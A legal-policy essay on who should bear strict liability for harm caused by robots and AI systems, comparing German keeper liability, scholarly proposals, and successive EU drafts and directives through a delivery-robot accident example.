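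In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider strict liability, under which a victim would have to prove only the damage, the robot's harmful functioning and the causal link between them. Wagner likens this approach to Prussian railway law.

Household robots differ from railways in who controls their safety. A Prussian railway company chose its engines, employed the drivers and maintained the track, so a rule aimed at the operator reached the party that could make the railway safer. The owner of a household robot mostly decides when to switch it on, while the maker decides how it recognises a child in its path and may be able to change this in every robot it has sold with a single update.

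Wagner therefore argues against strict liability for operators, which he thinks would generalise the keeper's liability under §7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) and so fall on the wrong party. Zech's survey of the literature lists Horst Eidenmüller and Gerald Spindler among those who favour strict liability for makers, and Sabine Gless and Ruth Janal among those who favour it for users or operators.

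The best argument for operator liability with compulsory insurance is that it gives the victim one defendant who is easy to find and able to pay. Somebody hit by a delivery robot can usually find out who runs it, but may have no idea who wrote the software or supplied the sensors. Keeper liability has worked well for car accidents for the same reason.

Zech doubts that compulsory insurance would work as well for digital systems, because there may be too many of them for every owner to register and insure. The insurance could also become expensive if it had to cover errors by distant data suppliers who paid nothing towards it. These objections are strongest for cheap household devices. A delivery company with 500 robots on public pavements could buy insurance as easily as a taxi firm does.

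Wagner would instead make the maker liable without proof of a defect, but only for the "digital danger", the risk that comes from the system's digital control. Many ordinary products now contain software, and without this limit the maker of a smart device would be strictly liable for any harm the device caused.

Under this limit, a smart fridge's digital danger would materialise if, for example, its software let the temperature rise overnight and the family fell ill from spoiled food. A foot broken by the fridge tipping over would not result from the digital danger, because an ordinary fridge could have done the same. The victim would then have to prove a defect under the usual rules.

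Cases with mixed causes are harder. The software might run the compressor for so long that a weak cable overheats and starts a fire. A court would have to decide whether the software or the cable caused the fire, and the victim might need an expert to examine what is left of the fridge. Holding the maker liable without proof of a defect would thus replace one difficult question with another, although it should be easier to show that the software was involved than to show what was wrong with it.

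A fridge is also probably not dangerous enough to justify strict liability. Zech avoids this problem by limiting his proposal to clearly defined high-risk systems, which would be unlikely to include fridges. A legislature would have to keep the list of systems up to date, with delays like those seen with aircraft and e-scooters.

### Self-driving cars as a test

Under §7 StVG, Germany already holds the operator, or keeper, of a self-driving car strictly liable. Jan-Erik Schirmer, another German private-law scholar, thinks the provision does not fit such cars. His doubt is understandable, because the keeper of an ordinary car drives it or chooses who does, while the keeper of a self-driving car leaves the driving to a system that somebody else designed. Zech still counts Schirmer among the supporters of operator liability for autonomous systems.

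Wagner disagrees with Schirmer about §7, and the history of the provision supports Wagner. §7 has never required a driving mistake, and keepers already have to pay when the brakes fail, so it is hard to see why a failure in the steering software should be different. Wagner's view concerns existing law for cars, and he does not want to extend that law to operators of other autonomous systems.

The legislature has also kept the keeper liable under §7 StVG in both of its reforms on automated driving. Amendments in 2017 allowed drivers to hand over control to an automated system while remaining ready to take it back. Amendments in 2021 allowed cars without a driver in approved operating areas, provided that a human "technical supervisor" can switch the system off from outside. If the automated system causes the damage, the caps on liability are twice the ordinary ones, at €10 million for death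 and injury and €2 million for property damage. The amendments gave manufacturers new safety duties but did not make them strictly liable.

An injured pedestrian can therefore claim from the keeper's insurer without knowing anything about the software. Zech observes that keeper liability mainly distributes the risk of car accidents and does little to reduce it. It does even less to reduce that risk once the keeper no longer drives.

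The insurer can put pressure on the maker by claiming back what it has paid to the victim, which is called recourse. It is well placed to do so because it handles many accidents and may notice that one model keeps making the same mistake. But under ordinary product liability it has to prove a defect. In the robot example, a court that did not know about the redesign would be unlikely to find that a robot without it was defective. Recourse would then fail, and the maker would still have no reason to spend the extra €1.

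Wagner's form of maker liability would remove this obstacle. Victims would keep their convenient claim against the keeper's insurer, and the insurer could pass the cost of digital failures on to the maker without proving a defect. This makes the dispute over who should be liable less stark for cars, because one party can pay the victim and another can bear the final cost. The main disadvantage is that some accidents would lead to two legal disputes.

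### Liability for a digital assistant's misconduct

Some scholars have asked whether the system itself could be liable. Wagner (2022) included this question in an article on autonomous systems and digital platforms. Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist, took a middle position in his 2018 article *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital legal subjects?"). He would give software agents a limited legal status and treat them as assistants of the person or firm that uses them. If the assistant behaved wrongfully, its principal would be liable, just as a business may be liable for an employee. The principal could not avoid liability by proving that they had chosen and supervised the system carefully.

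Teubner's rule makes the principal strictly liable, but this liability is not danger-based, because it requires misconduct by the machine. If a surgical robot operates flawlessly and the patient suffers a complication that no surgeon could have prevented, the hospital would not have to pay under Teubner's rule, though it might under a broad danger-based rule.

His proposal suits machines that make decisions people used to make, since courts already know how to judge a surgeon or a driver. But courts would have to choose a standard for the machine. A self-driving car may cause far fewer accidents than people do and still occasionally make a mistake that no human driver would. That mistake is misconduct if the court compares the car with a careful human, but it may not be if the court looks at the car's overall record.

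Because Teubner's rule needs a standard, it again faces the problem in the robot example: a court that does not know about the redesign cannot easily find that a robot misbehaved by lacking it. The rule also makes the user liable, who often cannot change the design. Wagner's proposal handles both problems better.

### Accident insurance for networked systems

Neither maker nor operator liability works well if nobody can tell which system caused the harm. For example, a self-driving car might brake suddenly because it received false data, and the car behind might crash into it. The victim can identify both cars but perhaps not the source of the data. If only the cars' makers and operators pay, the careless data supplier has no reason to improve. In a large network, it may be impossible to identify anybody as the cause.

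Zech therefore suggests that lawmakers consider a statutory "AI accident insurance" in the long term. In the short term he would leave it to the courts to adapt duties of care and the burden of proof, and in the medium term he would introduce danger-based liability for clearly defined digital systems. The insurance would become relevant once people could no longer avoid such systems in daily life.

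He models his proposal on the statutory insurance for accidents at work. A victim would have to show only that a covered type of digital system had been an essential condition of the injury, and would not have to identify the responsible firm. Everyone would be insured, but only makers and professional operators would pay contributions, and in return they would be exempt from liability.

Zech tries to avoid the weak incentives of the 1884 scheme by grading contributions according to risk and adding a surcharge for certain kinds of misconduct. The insurer could also recover what it paid from a firm that caused an accident by breaching its duties. The insurer would be a more equal opponent for a technology company than an injured consumer.

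These measures cannot fully solve the problem, because the insurer can impose a surcharge or take recourse only if it finds out who was responsible. If it cannot find out, careful and careless firms in the same risk class will pay the same, much as they did under the 1884 scheme. Zech's best answer is that a central insurer would collect information about many accidents and publish it. The insurer might discover that one supplier's data had contributed to dozens of crashes, which no single victim could have known.

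## European proposals for AI operators, 2019 to December 2026

While German scholars debated whether makers or operators should pay, the European Commission asked a group of 16 experts the same question. One of them was Gerald Spindler, whom Zech counts among the supporters of maker liability. The group met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. It recommended strict liability for operators but defined "operator" so broadly that the term could include the maker.

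### The operator with more control

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, started from the principle that similar risks call for similar liability rules. It thought a technology should be subject to strict liability only if it threatens other people with significant harm, comparable to the risks that strict liability already covers, and not merely because it is new.

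The group therefore had in mind machines of some weight and speed that move through public places, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots, and left out smart home appliances. It doubted that surgical and factory robots needed the rule, because patients can usually rely on a contract and factory staff on accident insurance. But if a transport robot left the factory and ran into a passer-by, the factory should have to pay without proof of fault.

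This is danger-based liability as German lawyers understand it. The group cites §7 StVG, the German liability rule for cars, as one of several national examples, not as a model.

The experts discussed at length whether the keeper or the maker should be liable. They noted two reasons to hold the maker liable: technical failures will cause most accidents once people stop driving, and the maker can prevent these at the lowest cost. In support of holding the keeper liable, they noted that the keeper decides when and where to use the machine and benefits from it. If the maker were liable, the keeper would also end up paying for the maker's insurance through the purchase price.

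The group proposed strict liability for the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. It recognised that a machine can have two operators. The owner of a self-driving car is its front-end operator because he decides on the trips, and the company that keeps updating its maps and software is its back-end operator. The group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever has more control.

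For a self-driving car, this test could lead to much the same result as Wagner's argument for maker liability. But an injured pedestrian may not know which operator had more control, so the group suggested that the legislature name the liable operator for each technology, for example the provider that enters a self-driving car in the national register.

The Commission was more cautious in the report on safety and liability that it published with its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. It asked for views on strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI with a special risk profile. For all other AI, it considered only making fault and causation easier to prove.

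### Parliament's draft regulation

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation, but it can ask the Commission to propose it. Parliament did so on 20 October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), contains the full text of a draft regulation.

The draft defines the front-end operator as whoever has some control over the system's risk and benefits from its operation. This definition is very close to that of a vehicle keeper in German law. Parliament compared the operator's control to that of a car owner but cited no German law. The back-end operator, who continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, has no counterpart in §7 StVG.

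Parliament's proposal replaced the expert group's test of who has more control with joint liability for all operators. The victim could claim the full amount from any of them without having to find out who controlled what. The operator who paid could then recover from the others in proportion to their control.

However, a back-end operator who was also the system's maker remained under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which imposes liability only for defective products. Since makers often run the back end themselves, the party with the most control would often have escaped strict liability.

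Strict liability applied only to high-risk systems, meaning those with a significant potential to cause harm that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Harm is random if nobody can say beforehand who will suffer it. People crossing a public square are exposed to such harm, but a surgical robot's patient is not, because the hospital knows whom the robot will operate on.

A system also had to be on an exhaustive list in an annex. Germany's Environmental Liability Act uses the same method, but under the European proposal the Commission could have amended the list without a new statute and would have reviewed it at least every six months. This would probably have avoided delays like the ten-year wait for a German aircraft law.

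Bertolini and Episcopo argue in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the expert group's distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty. Parliament's exhaustive list of high-risk systems would remove most of that uncertainty if it were filled in, but the annex to the adopted text is empty. The first draft by Axel Voss, the German member who led the work in Parliament, had listed drones, highly automated vehicles, traffic management systems, autonomous robots and street-cleaning machines.

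In the resolution, Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm, but the draft's articles contain no such rule.

**Defences.** The operator of a high-risk system could not escape liability by proving that he had taken care or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The ban on the second argument resembles the Prussian Railway Act's rule that a railway could not cite the dangerous nature of its undertaking as a defence. As in most of the German statutes, force majeure was a defence and the victim's own fault reduced the claim. The operator could not exclude liability by contract, which German railway law has also prohibited since 1871.

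The draft capped the operator's liability at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. These limits applied to each operation of the system, however many people it harmed. If a self-driving bus injured ten people and each had a loss of €400,000, they would have received €200,000 each under the draft. The German cap of €10 million for automated vehicles would cover their losses in full.

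Parliament justified the low limits by saying that the regulation dealt with harm to a single person from a single operation. That reasoning conflicts with the draft's rule for sharing the money among several victims. The draft also gave the regulation priority over conflicting national strict liability, so putting self-driving cars on the list could have left German accident victims worse off. The draft's provisions on the extent of compensation do not mention pain and suffering, which German danger-based liability has covered since 2002.

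The draft gave injured people 30 years from the date of the harm to bring a claim. German injury claims usually expire much sooner, three years after the end of the year in which the victim learns of the harm and who is liable. Under the draft, claims for property damage expired 10 years after the damage or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever came first.

Parliament's proposal required front-end operators of high-risk systems to insure their liability up to the caps. Back-end operators needed business or product liability insurance. Parliament took compulsory car insurance as its precedent, but admitted that insurers lacked the data to price AI risks. The expert group had already warned that compulsory insurance can block a technology if no insurer will cover it.

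**Other systems.** For AI that was not on the list, the operator was liable only for fault, but the court presumed it. German law treats a driver who is not the car's keeper the same way. To rebut the presumption, the operator had to prove that he had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. Even a careful operator had to pay if the harm was caused by a hacker who could not be traced or had no money.

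### Objections to the draft

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wagner (2021) calls the focus on users in the European Parliament's draft regulation misguided because manufacturers determine the safety features of AI systems. He also argues that the concept of the back-end operator causes needless friction with product liability. The draft's text supports this criticism, since it needs separate rules for a manufacturer who is the front-end operator, the back-end operator or the only operator. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, also finds that the draft does not conclusively settle manufacturers' responsibility.

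The draft's defenders can reply that it was only part of Parliament's plan. Parliament also wanted a revised Product Liability Directive that would cover developers, programmers and back-end operators, and it asked the Commission to consider reversing the burden of proof in certain cases. The draft focused on operators because victims usually encounter them first.

That is a good reason to let the victim claim from the operator, but such claims put little pressure on the maker. As with keeper liability for cars, an operator who had paid the victim could recover the money from the maker only if there was a defect.

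Wagner also objects that strict liability for high-risk systems would interfere with existing national regimes, and that the rule for ordinary systems would force some countries to give up rules more generous to victims. France, for example, already makes people liable without fault for things in their keeping. A recital in the draft's preamble says that stricter national laws continue to apply, but the article on ordinary systems does not repeat this. Parliament could have fixed the problem by adding a sentence to that article.

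In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wendehorst, who was a member of the expert group, considers the draft much more mature than the 2017 resolution on robotics. She separates risks to safety, such as death, injury and property damage, from risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Strict liability suits safety risks better, because a broken leg is harm whatever caused it, while a rejected job applicant has suffered a legal wrong only if the rejection was unlawful. An employer that uses software to choose among 200 applicants for one job cannot owe damages to all 199 who are rejected. The court has to decide whether the selection was discriminatory, but strict liability is supposed to make judging the decision unnecessary.

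The draft mostly fit this distinction, because it concentrated on life, health and property. Its coverage of "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss fit less well. An unsuccessful job applicant loses a salary, so the courts would have had to decide where that category ends.

### The retreat to fault and defect

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that kept liability based on fault. A court could order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and could presume a breach of duty if they refused. Once the victim had established fault, the court could also presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output.

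The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) accompanied the proposal. The Commission considered strict liability with compulsory insurance, but chose to proceed in stages and revisit it five years after the deadline for national implementation. Even with quick adoption, that review would not have happened until about 2030.

In September 2024, Parliament's own researchers recommended that the proposed AI liability directive cover more systems and include strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The Commission instead announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and would consider whether to try another approach. Voss, who was also in charge of this directive in Parliament, opposed the decision. The withdrawal became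 final later that year.

The European Parliament's study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (July 2025) describes the history of European technology regulation as "a great reversal". According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), the study finds both the withdrawn proposal and the new product liability rules inadequate. It recommends a separate strict liability regime for systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

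Using the AI Act's definition would save lawmakers from writing a second list, but that definition also covers software for recruitment and credit scoring. Anyone who accepts Wendehorst's distinction would have to limit strict liability to physical harm or write a second list.

The other proposal of September 2022 became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Wagner (2022) notes that the proposal extended the concept of a product to intangible digital goods. Software, including AI, is now a product even if the customer only downloads it. The maker is also liable for defects that an update or the system's own learning causes after the sale, as long as the maker still controls the product.

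The victim still has to prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive makes this easier through presumptions that the maker can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the maker refuses to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breached mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect is likely.

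The maker also keeps the defence that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may abolish it. The expert group had wanted to exclude this defence for emerging digital technologies. Someone harmed by a robot that has learned to do something nobody could have predicted may therefore still receive no compensation.

Germany has to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989 to implement the directive. The draft the justice ministry published in September 2025 follows the directive closely and drops the €85 million cap on liability for personal injury. It does not introduce danger-based liability for AI.

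### Whether insurers will cover AI

Danger-based liability for cars works largely because every keeper has an insurer to pay claims. No EU rule requires operators to carry insurance just because they use AI. A self-driving car must be insured because it is a car, but the operator of another kind of robot may have only an ordinary business policy or no insurance.

Some insurers cover AI failures, while others are moving to exclude AI risks. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover for failures of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched a liability policy for underperforming AI, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. But in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

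These exclusions are American, and they concern systems that produce text or images more than robots on pavements. But they show that a lawmaker cannot assume ordinary business insurance will cover AI. The caps that the expert group suggested would help, since an insurer can price a risk more easily if it knows the most it could have to pay. A lawmaker could also accept other security, such as a bank guarantee, as German environmental law does.

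### One accident under three regimes

Suppose a delivery company runs a robot that another firm built and keeps updating. The robot knocks down a pedestrian, whose medical costs and lost earnings come to €60,000. The robot's records show that it hit her, but nobody can prove a defect or find anyone who was careless.

| Regime | Who could be liable | What she must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
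| 2020 draft, robot on the high-risk list | Delivery company | The robot's operation caused her injury | The company pays €60,000 |
| 2020 draft, robot not on the list | Delivery company | The robot's operation caused her injury | The company pays unless it proves that it took proper care |
| 2022 proposal | Anyone at fault | Fault and injury; the court may presume the link between the fault and the robot's behaviour | Nobody pays |
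| 2024 directive | Maker | Defect, injury and the link between them, with the help of presumptions | Nobody pays unless the court presumes a defect and the maker cannot rebut it |

In the first case, the delivery company compensates the pedestrian but cannot recover the money from the maker, because it cannot prove a defect either. The strict rule therefore gives the maker no direct reason to improve the robot.

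Under the 2024 directive, the outcome depends largely on how the accident happened. If the robot drove into her while she was standing still, a court might see an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The maker would then have to show that the robot was as safe as people could expect. If she stepped out from behind a parked van and no robot could have stopped in time, the maker could probably show this, and she would bear the loss.

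German traffic law probably wouldn't help her either, because delivery robots usually move at walking pace and §8 StVG still exempts most vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h from the keeper's strict liability.
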